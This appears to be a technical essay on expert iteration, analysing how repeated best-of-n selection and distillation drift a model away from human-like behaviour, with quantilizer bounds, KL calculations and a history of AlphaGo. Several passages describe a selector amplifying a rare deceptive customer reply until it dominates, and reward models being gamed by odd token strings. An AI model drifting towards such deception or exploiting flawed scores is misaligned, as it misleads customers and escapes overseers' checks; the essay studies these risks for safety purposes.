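# Repeated selection and distillation: how AI systems trained on their own best outputs leave the human-like distribution

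## The loop, and what staying human-like is meant to guarantee

Expert iteration trains an AI system on its own best outputs. The model generates several outputs for a task, a selection step picks the best, and further training teaches the model to produce similar outputs on the first try. The loop then repeats with the improved model. Developers have used versions of this loop to build Go programs, language models that solve mathematics problems, and chat assistants.

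Many of these systems start with a model trained to imitate records of what people did, so at first it does roughly what a person would do. This is useful for safety because people follow many rules that nobody writes into a task's description, and a good imitator learns those rules along with the skill. Choosing the best of a few human-like outputs changes the behaviour only a little, and a short proof bounds the change. Repeating the loop ten or a hundred times can move the model much further from what a person would do.

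Suppose a shop uses a language model to draft its replies to customers. The human distribution, h, gives the probability that real staff would write each possible reply. The base model, p_0, has learned from the shop's archive and approximates h. When a customer writes that a parcel is late, p_0 drafts ten replies and an overseer sends the one she likes best. That reply is still something a member of staff might have written on a good day. At the end of the month, the shop retrains the model on the replies she sent, so that it learns to produce in one try what used to take ten tries and a judge. Researchers call this step distillation. It completes one round, and the retrained model, p_1, is the generator for the next. The generator after k rounds is p_k.

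The selector can be the overseer, a tree search through possible moves, a program that checks the final answer to a sum, or a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output). Some selectors use best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n drafts. Others use a pass/fail filter, which keeps every draft that meets a test.

### Why human-like behaviour might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training a model to be indistinguishable from people pushes it towards a safe target. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of anyone. Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper rebutting six counterarguments, several of which involve a subroutine that takes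 over the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals. They limit their claim to imitation learners and say that other kinds of AI worry them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discusses the same attraction in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" that predicts what its user would do, and does it, will not plot to take over the world unless the user would. This is appealing because believing it takes little understanding, and nobody has to specify human values or list forbidden acts.

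Both arguments concern a system that only imitates humans. Once a selector picks among the imitations, the output is no longer typical of humans, and both arguments need a measure of how atypical it is.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that staff answer the late-parcel message in only three ways, and that a new generator has shifted the proportions as follows.

| Reply | Human distribution h | New generator | Density ratio |
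|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 58% | 0% | 0 |
| Apology with an honest new delivery date | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| False claim that the parcel is already on the van | 2% | 20% | 10 |

The density ratio is how many times more probable an output is under the new generator than under the reference, here h. KL divergence boils the whole column down to one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the outputs that the new generator actually produces:

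$$KL(p\,||\,h) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{h(x)}$$

For the table, this gives 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 10, or about 1.0 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives any probability. The new generator has dropped the short apology from its support, but both measures remain finite. If the generator began to write a fourth kind of reply that no member of staff would ever write, the density ratio for that reply and the KL divergence would both be infinite, however rarely the reply appeared.

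### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, formally defined a way to select high-scoring actions while staying close to human behaviour. Her quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. In that case, the quantilizer imitates people when q = 1, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

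The table above shows a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a selector that rates customers' immediate satisfaction, and so ranks the false claim first. The top tenth of h consists of the whole 2% of false claims plus 8 percentage points of honest dates. Multiplying these by ten gives 20% false claims and 80% honest dates.

The guarantee takes two lines. A quantilizer Q only takes a slice of h with total probability q and rescales it to one, so for every output x

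$$Q(x) \le \frac{h(x)}{q}.$$

Multiply both sides by any cost c(x) that is never negative, and sum over the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x h(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_h[c].$$

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level. If each false claim costs the shop £100 and other replies cost nothing, staff replies cost an average of £2 each and the quantilizer's cost £20, ten times as much and the most the bound allows. The proof doesn't depend on how replies are scored, so the bound holds even though the selector in this example gives the worst reply the highest score.

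In a more serious example from MIRI, a system with the goal of cutting cancer rates might score well by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If that plan is very unlikely under the reference distribution, the quantilizer will seldom choose it, despite its high score. The same reasoning answers an old objection to systems that aim for "good enough" results, which is that such a system could get one by building a ruthless maximiser. A quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximiser if people rarely do.

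Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. An adversary who knows the strategy and can choose where the harm lies will concentrate it on the output with the highest density ratio, so a guarantee against unknown harm has to cap that ratio everywhere. The best-scoring strategy under that cap gives the top-ranked outputs as much probability as the cap allows. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that a strategy has no guaranteed minimum performance if it gives any probability to an action outside the support of the human demonstrations.

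A cap on KL divergence is weaker than a cap on the density ratio, because KL is an average. Suppose an output has a human probability of one in a billion, and a new generator produces it once in a thousand tries. The output has become a million times likelier, but the KL divergence has risen by only about 0.013 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result for heavy-tailed quantities, those whose extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. For any such quantity, there is a distribution with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference and an arbitrarily large average. The construction raises the probability of exceeding some remote threshold t to roughly c/t, which moves the average by about c, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For light-tailed quantities, a bound on KL does bound the average.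 The reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring about scores but less so about harm.

The quantilizer's own bound rests on assumptions that are easy to pass over.

The reference distribution has to be safe, because ten times its expected harm may be tolerable only if that harm is small. MIRI concedes that the method "depends strongly" on how one specifies the distribution.

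The bound also covers only a single decision. If the harms of separate replies simply add up, the expected harm from a thousand replies is still at most 1/q times that from a thousand human replies. But some harms arise only from a combination of replies. Ten false claims in a row to the same customer might bring a lawsuit where one would not. Staff who choose independently would make ten in a row with probability 0.02 to the tenth power, while the quantilizer does so with probability 0.2 to the tenth, which is ten billion times as high.

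Someone also has to know q. This is easy for best-of-n, because an output can win only if it is among the n draws. That happens with probability at most n times h(x), so the density ratio never exceeds n. For a pass/fail filter, the cap is one divided by the share of drafts that pass. There is also a cap when an overseer keeps asking for fresh drafts until she likes one, but she doesn't know its value.

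The two-line proof also assumes that cost is never negative. Carey splits true performance into the explicit score and an implicit part that the score leaves out, and asks which strategy has the best guarantee. If the implicit part can do unlimited damage but only limited good, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it can do unlimited good but only limited damage, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or plain imitation. If it is unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee. The short apologies, for example, may keep customers loyal in a way that no score records. If so, selection has discarded a benefit, and the proof does not count that as a loss.

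### Why anyone runs the loop more than once

Given a bound like this, one might take the tenfold risk once and stop. Developers have two reasons to carry on.

Selection can only choose from what the imitator produces. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* illustrates this with the decision transformer, a model that learns from recorded human play of a game such as Breakout and then plays as if it were a human who gets a high score. It can reach the upper end of human skill, but it won't go much beyond that or explore novel strategies. To overcome this limit, the essay proposes online generative modelling, which records the system's own games and uses them as training data. In the essay's preferred version, the system aims for a fixed percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, so the target rises as the recorded games improve.

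The other reason is the amount of computation needed. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the obvious way to build a quantilizer out of a language model, which is to sample about 1/q outputs and keep the best. The essay argues that the gain is small for the computation involved. Ten bits of selection means generating about a thousand drafts every time a customer writes in. A comment under the essay suggests distillation, which here means training a student model on the filtered outputs. The shop then generates the thousand drafts only once, and afterwards a single draft comes from the improved distribution. Another comment proposes repeating the process, asking only for the research of a pretty good biologist and letting what counts as pretty good for the model drift upwards over time. A sceptical reply says that a continuous path might well lead from the median human to a very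 dangerous model, and that small steps would not prevent anyone from following it.

### Five places where the guarantee can fail

The two-line proof concerns a single exact draw from h. A system that runs the loop departs from that in five places.

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base model, which may differ from the humans it imitates. Suppose the base model has learned the archive imperfectly and writes the false claim 6% of the time instead of 2%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 on top of it writes the claim 60% of the time, which is within ten times the base model's rate but thirty times the staff's. The base model tends to differ more from the staff in situations the archive does not cover. Minimizing KL divergence from the human can also select a bad imitator. In an Arbital example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds,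 and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed. The person never stacks that slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes the KL divergence infinite. Failing every time gives a KL divergence of ln 20, about 3 nats, so the robot that always fails counts as the best imitator.

Selection within a round can be stronger than "best of ten" suggests. If an overseer picks the best of ten complete replies, the density ratio is at most ten. If a search builds a six-sentence reply by keeping the best of ten candidates for each sentence, the ratio for the whole reply can be up to a million.

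Distillation adds further error because the network has to generalise from a finite number of selected replies. If those replies all happen to name a delivery hour, the retrained model may name one to a customer whose parcel the shop has lost, which no member of staff would do. Carey ran what amounts to one round of selection and distillation on three control tasks, with a deliberately flawed score for each. In all three, networks trained to copy only the top-scoring fraction of recorded human games beat systems that directly optimised the flawed score. The results were weaker against networks that copied all the recorded games. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, copying only the top 1% of 3,835 recorded episodes clearly helped. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, selective copying did somewhat worse than copying everything. Video Pinball was the only task where the theorem's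 condition on hidden cost held, but the theorem covers the exact quantilizer, which these networks only approximated from samples. With only 380 recorded pinball games to rank, the weak result there is perhaps not surprising.

Many training methods penalise the generator for moving away from a reference model, its anchor, which can either stay fixed throughout the loop or follow the generator. With a moving anchor, the second round applies the quantilizer with q = 0.1 to the new generator in the table instead of to h, and the top tenth then consists entirely of false claims. Each round stays within its tenfold cap, but a reply that 2% of staff would write has become the only reply the model writes. After k such rounds, the cap relative to h is (1/q)^k. Best-of-n compounds in the same way. This growth in distance over rounds is called drift. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*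 acknowledges that, given enough rounds, deception could come to look "both normal and high-reward" to the system. Its author hopes that such behaviour would at first be rare and hesitant, and that people would have time to rate it poorly.

That hope depends on the evaluator, which is the remaining weakness. A single round doesn't require a good selector, because the bound holds for any score. After several rounds the bound is so loose that most of the remaining protection comes from the selector's accuracy, and by then it is scoring unfamiliar outputs. Kwa and colleagues say the main purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the model's outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. They also searched for odd strings of tokens (words and word fragments) that one reward model would overrate, and found some that scored above the base model's ordinary outputs. A model that produced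 the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is a small gain for so much divergence. The divergence is that large because the base model gives such strings almost no probability. If the anchor moves along with a generator that has learned to write them, producing them adds less divergence.

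## A worked calculation: what five or ten exact rounds do

With a moving anchor, the density ratio can grow to (1/q)^k in the worst case, but a real generator might stay well below that. For best-of-n, a little algebra gives the actual distance if distillation is perfect and the score is continuous, so that two drafts never tie. Perfect distillation means that p_1 exactly matches the distribution that selection produced from p_0, and likewise in every later round.

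### Repeating best-of-n

Let F(s) be the probability that a draft from p_0 scores s or less. The best of n drafts scores s or less only if all n of them do, which happens with probability F(s)^n. Perfect distillation makes F^n the score distribution of p_1. The second round takes the best of n drafts from p_1, so it raises F^n to the nth power. After k rounds the score distribution is

$$F_k(s) = F(s)^{\,n^k}.$$

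Five rounds of best-of-four therefore have the same effect as drawing 1,024 drafts from p_0 and keeping the best, and ten rounds are equivalent to drawing about a million. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to save computation by repeating best-of-n with a small n to get the result of a very large one.

To get the distance, write N for n^k and describe each draft by its percentile u in p_0's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under p_0 every percentile is equally likely. Under p_k, the probability of a percentile below u is u^N, so the density ratio at u is the derivative, N u^(N−1). It is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals N. Averaging its logarithm over the outputs of p_k gives

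$$KL(p_k\,||\,p_0) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The table below applies this to n = 4. The win rate, N/(N+1), is the probability that a draft from p_k outscores a draft from p_0. The last column tracks the output the selector ranks highest, which has a one-in-a-million probability under p_0.

| Rounds | N | KL from p_0 (nats) | Win rate against p_0 | Probability of the top-ranked output |
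|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.0016% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 0.0064% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 99.998% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 99.9999% | 65% |

Each round has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the generator just before it. Over five rounds these sum to 3.18, but the KL divergence from the original generator is 5.93. The total is larger because KL is averaged over the new generator's own outputs. The first round makes the best drafts almost four times as likely, a log ratio of about ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But p_1 still produces many middling drafts, which gained less or became rarer, and they pull the average down to 0.64. By the fifth round, nearly all the generator's outputs are drafts that each early round made almost four times as likely. Averaged over p_5's outputs, the first round contributes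 1.38 nats, the second 1.37, the third 1.34, the fourth 1.20 and the fifth 0.64. Every further round adds about 1.39 nats to the total.

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor won't see this. In every round, the new model beats the old one 80% of the time and is 0.64 nats away from it, but a small distance in each round doesn't guarantee a small total distance. Win rates against p_0 are not much more informative, because they are close to 100% after three rounds. Between the fifth and tenth rounds, the win rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, while the top-ranked output goes from one reply in a thousand to about two in three. If that output is harmful, almost all of the harm comes after the win rate has almost stopped rising.

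The calculation also shows that repeated selection eventually makes even very good replies rare. A reply at the 99th percentile of p_0, such as one that an excellent member of staff might write, is 34 times as likely after three rounds as it was under p_0. After four rounds it is only 20 times as likely, and after five it is nearly thirty times rarer, because a typical batch of drafts now contains something the selector ranks higher. Other good replies also become more common for a while and then disappear, whereas any reply below roughly the 63rd percentile becomes rarer from the first round.

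Best-of-N can also be translated into the more usual kind of training, which maximises a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is the exact solution to such a problem when the reward is (roughly) the logarithm of a draft's percentile and the penalty has weight 1/(N−1). One round of best-of-four corresponds to a weight of 1/3, and five rounds correspond to 1/1,023. Even with no change in settings, the repeated loop behaves like a training run whose penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks at least fourfold with each round.

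A developer who wants p_k to beat p_0 this often has to accept about this much divergence, whatever method they use. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point.

### When outputs are discrete

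For discrete outputs such as text, where drafts are sometimes identical, ln n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had used the formula as the exact value for years.

Their simplest counterexample is a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a selector that prefers 1. Best-of-four writes 1 in fifteen cases out of sixteen. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, and the formula gives 0.64. After five rounds the model almost always writes 1, and the true divergence from the original model is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.93. The formula's value keeps rising with further rounds, but the true divergence levels off because selection can't change a model that already always writes the top-ranked output.

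How much this matters depends on how probable the individual outputs are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For a single round of best-of-four, that error is negligible unless a few replies account for most of the probability. For five rounds, the result guarantees an error under 0.01 nats only if no reply is more likely than about one in 200 million. Long letters to a customer would easily meet that condition, but replies to a question with an obvious short answer would not. When Beirami and colleagues tried "What is the capital of France?" on one of Google's Gemma models, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Gui and colleagues also note that individual responses are usually so improbable that the true divergence is very close to the formula's value.

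The correction is reassuring about short answers, but it barely changes the divergence for the one-in-a-million output in the table. If that output is discrete and the rest of the distribution is continuous, the true divergence after ten rounds is 12.83 nats instead of 12.86. With more rounds, it levels off at 13.8 nats, the divergence for a model that produces only that output.

Exact selection cannot leave the support of the base model, however many rounds are run. Since p_k(x) is never more than n^k times p_0(x), an output with zero probability under p_0 keeps zero probability. But a standard language model gives every possible string some probability, including strings that no person would ever write. The support of p_0 is therefore much larger than that of h, and this limit excludes no strings. An output that p_0 would write once in 10^30 tries becomes the most common one after fifty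 exact rounds of best-of-four, if the selector ranks it highest.

### A pass/fail filter stops after one round

A filter with a fixed test behaves quite differently. Suppose a share a of p_0's drafts pass. Keeping the passes and distilling them perfectly gives

$$p_1(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{a}\ \text{ if } x \text{ passes}, \qquad p_1(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

p_1 is the base model conditioned on passing. All of its outputs pass, so a second round removes nothing and p_2 equals p_1. The density ratio relative to the base model is 1/a for every surviving output, so the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/a) after the first round and every later one.

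Suppose the shop uses a filter that keeps every reply telling the customer when to expect the parcel, and that p_0 matches the staff exactly. The honest delivery date (40% of replies) and the false claim about the van (2%) both pass. After one round their shares are 95.2% and 4.8%, and further rounds don't change them. The filter doesn't remove the lie, but it doesn't increase it relative to the honest reply either. If a selector instead ranks the lie first, repeated best-of-four selection raises the lie's share from 2% to 8%, 28%, 73% and 99% over the first four rounds.

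Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this conditioned distribution the filtered model. He proves that it is the closest distribution to the base model in KL divergence among those whose outputs always pass. It also keeps the base model's odds between any two passing outputs. If people prefer one correct proof to another by three to one, and p_0 has learned that preference, the filtered model keeps it.

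The cap can still be large. It is 3.9 nats on a prompt where 2% of drafts pass, and 6.9 nats where 0.1% pass, which is more than five rounds of best-of-four produce. On a hard problem, the first round of filtering changes the distribution a lot and later rounds leave it unchanged. The density ratio therefore stays at 1/a, so the quantilizer's bound on expected harm, with the pass rate as q, holds after any number of rounds.

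Beirami and colleagues give a way to measure that jump when an overseer keeps asking for drafts until she likes one. If she accepts the Mth draft, she adds up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1), or records zero if she accepts the first. Accepting the third draft therefore counts as 1.5 nats. For a fixed standard of acceptance, the average of these sums is exactly ln(1/a). Any one sum is noisy, but she can calculate it from the number of drafts she rejected, without access to the model's probabilities.

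Best-of-n and the filter differ so much because they use different kinds of score. Suppose best-of-four used a score with only two values, pass and fail, and broke ties at random. After k rounds, the share of outputs that pass would rise from a to 1 − (1−a)^(4^k), which approaches one, while the relative odds among passing outputs would stay the same. Best-of-four would then have the same cap as the filter but approach it more slowly. The drift in the table never stops because the selector's score also makes fine distinctions among drafts that are already acceptable, so every round favours some of them over others.

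### How real training breaks the cap

The filter calculation treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on passing answers to easy prompts also changes its answers to hard ones. Suppose 0.1% of p_0's drafts pass on some hard prompt, so the cap there is 6.9 nats. Suppose also that training on the easy prompts has given the generator a peculiar phrasing that p_0 would have used on the hard prompt once in a million tries. If the generator now uses it every time, the divergence on that prompt is at least 13.8 nats, twice the cap. The filter will not correct this as long as replies with the phrasing pass.

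Developers cannot simply remove this leakage, because much of the method's value depends on it. If p_0 never passes on a prompt, there are no examples to copy, so an exact loop would always fail on it. Any improvement on such prompts has to come from generalisation.

A changing test moves the generator past the cap that a fixed test sets. If the developer keeps the top quarter of the current generator's drafts in every round, the passing score rises each time. After k rounds the generator writes only what lay in the top 4^(−k) of p_0's drafts, and its divergence from p_0 is k times ln 4. That is 6.9 nats after five rounds and 13.9 after ten, slightly more than with best-of-four. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a rising percentile target of this kind. Swapping one test for another has a similar effect. The generator's exact distribution is then p_0 conditioned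 on passing every test so far, and the cap is minus the logarithm of the chance that a p_0 draft would pass them all. Five independent tests that each pass a quarter of drafts leave one draft in 1,024.

The calculation also fails with finite samples, even with a fixed test and a single prompt. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares repeated retraining to the Wright–Fisher model in genetics, in which each generation is drawn at random, with replacement, from the one before. Although no variant has an advantage, all but one eventually die out in a finite population.

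Suppose the shop retrains each month on twenty passing replies about late parcels. The false claim appears in one in 21 passing replies, so there is a 38% chance that the first month's sample doesn't include it. If the retrained model copies its sample exactly, the claim then never returns unless someone adds outside data. The claim could instead take over completely. Its expected share is the same in every round, so the chance that it eventually takes over is its starting share, 4.8%. The model would then always write a reply that 2% of staff would write, at a distance of 3.9 nats instead of the 0.87 that the exact filter allows. Larger samples slow the process. With m replies per round, the chance that two random replies differ falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/m each time, so with twenty replies it falls by about 40% in ten months.

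For best-of-n, finite sampling partly protects against rare harmful outputs. Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask about late parcels and the model drafts four replies to each. The one-in-a-million reply from the table has only a 4% chance of appearing among the first 40,000 drafts. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies its sample exactly will never write it. If it does appear, it wins every comparison, and its numbers grow almost fourfold each round until it dominates. The exact calculation therefore gives a steady rise to 65%, while a finite sample gives the reply roughly a one-in-25 chance of dominating. Real networks fall in between, because they leave a little probability on things they haven't seen.

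Experiments find drift of roughly this kind. In *Break Step* (2026), eight language models trained on their own text for three generations. In five of them, a slow drift remained when each generation used fresh random seeds, consistent with errors accumulating across generations. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, ended at about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. Another model, Granite-3.3-2B, produced word salad in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third. Its diversity score still stayed near the maximum because no two samples were alike, so a diversity score is a poor substitute for measuring the distance from p_0.

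*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) proposes that a model may lose variety when it trains on its own correct answers, because drawing independent solutions and keeping the correct ones reinforces the strategies it already prefers. In the paper's experiments, training on deliberately varied wrong answers worked better than training on correct answers drawn in the ordinary way, which suggests that a narrower range of strategies hurts performance.

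### Why reinforcement learning overshoots the filtered model

Many developers use reinforcement learning instead of copying passing outputs. This adjusts the model directly to raise its pass rate, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Maximising the pass rate alone need not produce the filtered model, because a model that has memorised one correct answer scores 100%, the same as a model that writes all the correct answers in their original proportions.

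Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution approaches the filtered model. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single answer, but spreading probability over all passing answers in the right proportions requires coordinating choices at every point in the text. With a weak penalty, any small gain in pass rate outweighs any amount of lost variety, so training moves towards the memorised answer.

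He demonstrates this on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a sequence of three symbols drawn from 0, 1 and 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last symbols match. About 35% of the base model's outputs pass, so the filtered model is only about 1.05 nats from the base model. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third can't depend directly on the first. It can guarantee a pass only by restricting its outputs to a few fixed patterns.

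With a penalty weight of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences, 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six passing sequences to which training gave almost no probability. Dymetman calculated that 67% of the trained model's probability would have to move to match the filtered model, compared with about 37% for the best model of the same limited type that he could find. That better model passes less often, so the training objective never selects it. Even a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly collapsed when training began from the base model with a weak penalty.

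This is a toy example with 27 outputs, and Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction. Larger systems show the pattern too. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. They counted a question as solved if repeated sampling found at least one correct answer. At the numbers of samples they used, more questions went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. The trained models were more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but they had lost some of its other solutions.

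*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which training measures KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty penalises the generator for writing what its target would not write, but hardly at all for omitting what the target would write. Copying the base model's passing outputs does the reverse, so it preserves more variety but produces more failures. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, using objectives ranging between these two extremes. Models trained near the copying end solved the most theorems in at least one of 256 attempts, more than any other method they compared. A loop that copies its passing outputs should therefore stay closer to the filtered model than one that maximises the pass rate, although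 generalisation and finite samples remain problems.

### Selecting at every step of a long task

So far each output has been a single choice. When a task takes several steps, the ratios multiply, as they did for the reply built sentence by sentence. Keeping the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a complete course of action 10^10 times as likely as it was under the base model. The selected system takes ten top-tenth actions in a row every time, which the base model would do once in ten billion tries, so the whole plan is much rarer under the base model than any single action in it.

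Beirami and colleagues prove that when best-of-n selects a text block by block, the KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the one-round formula. Ten blocks of best-of-four therefore give at most 6.4 nats, compared with 12.9 for ten rounds on whole replies, although the density ratio is capped at 4^10 in both cases. The divergence is smaller with blocks because each block's log ratio is averaged over the choices the selector makes for that block, whereas later rounds concentrate the outputs where earlier rounds had already raised the probability most.

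A loop can also combine repeated rounds with selection at each step. Five rounds of best-of-four at each of ten steps allow a density ratio of up to 4^50, or about 10^30. Developers have a separate reason to select in blocks, since this can reach a similar balance of reward and divergence to selecting whole responses, with an n about ten times smaller.

One remedy is to rank complete plans and choose from the top tenth, which restores the tenfold cap but makes selection much weaker. Quantilization for sequential decisions refines this idea. It models the task as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another with known probabilities. It looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gets a high reward without visiting any state far more often than a reference policy does. The largest ratio of visits corresponds to 1/q. If harm attaches to individual states and adds up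 over time, expected harm is at most that ratio times the reference policy's, however many steps the task has. An algorithm can find the best such policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

That removes the compounding over steps, but only for harms that the states record. Ten false claims to the same customer count as worse than ten separate ones only if the state includes what the shop has already told her. The reference policy must also stay fixed, or the ratios multiply from round to round as before.

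## Go: from imitating professionals to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, ran the loop without a human reference policy. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built it, had earlier made versions that began by imitating people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever encloses more of the board wins. The rules determine the result of every game, and researchers can compare the programs' play with centuries of recorded human games.

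### One round of the loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network is the generator, and a tree search is the selector.

For each move in a game, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of possible play. At every position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

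$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that took it, Q is the average result they estimated for it, and c is a constant. The second term steers early simulations towards moves with high P. It shrinks as a move is visited more often, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path.

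Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 160 and 1,040 times. The visit shares are 25%, 10% and 65%, and these become the network's training target for that position. The target gives the third move 6.5 times its original probability, and the target's KL divergence from the network's original output is about 0.9 nats.

Unlike best-of-n, tree search doesn't cap the density ratio. If the search tries a move at all, that move's share of visits can approach 100%, however small its original probability was. To give every legal move a chance of being tried, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter.

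The program plays both sides of each game. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random, weighted by the search's visit counts, and after that it plays the most visited move. In the distillation step, training adjusts the network to match the search's visit shares and to predict the winner. The next search starts from the retrained network's better guesses, so it finds better moves.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best network, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. In the exact calculation, this kind of comparison with the immediate predecessor hides accumulated drift. Training never compared any version with human play.

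### Expert iteration in Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name "expert iteration" and applied the algorithm to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. The paper uses a fast neural network as the apprentice and a slow tree search as the expert. The apprentice plays games against itself, the expert chooses moves in positions from those games, and the apprentice learns to imitate those choices. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next search, so the expert gets stronger every round.

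The search and the apprentice help each other a great deal. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Distillation also lost little of the search's strength. After extra training on positions from its own play, the apprentice, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the unguided search it had learned from.

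Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and the other learned the share of search visits each move received, as AlphaGo Zero's does. Their error rates at predicting the search's choice differed by less than a percentage point, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of their games. Training on visit shares penalises a network less for confusing two moves of similar strength, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters. Two networks can therefore match the moves they imitate equally often and still play differently, which is a reason for caution about the figures for Go below.

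### Three starting points

The first AlphaGo started by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions outside its training data. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning, making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

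In the full program, though, the search worked better when the weaker, human-trained network proposed the moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. Language models similarly lose variety when they are trained to raise their pass rate. The 2016 AlphaGo was therefore close to one very strong round of selection applied to a network trained to imitate people. Its evaluation of positions came partly from self-play, but the network that proposed moves was never trained on the search's results.

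AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, did go through the loop. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept some hand-designed inputs from earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it played random moves at first.

| Program | Where training began | Did the network learn from the search? | Elo |
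|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | No | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | Random play | Yes | 5,185 |

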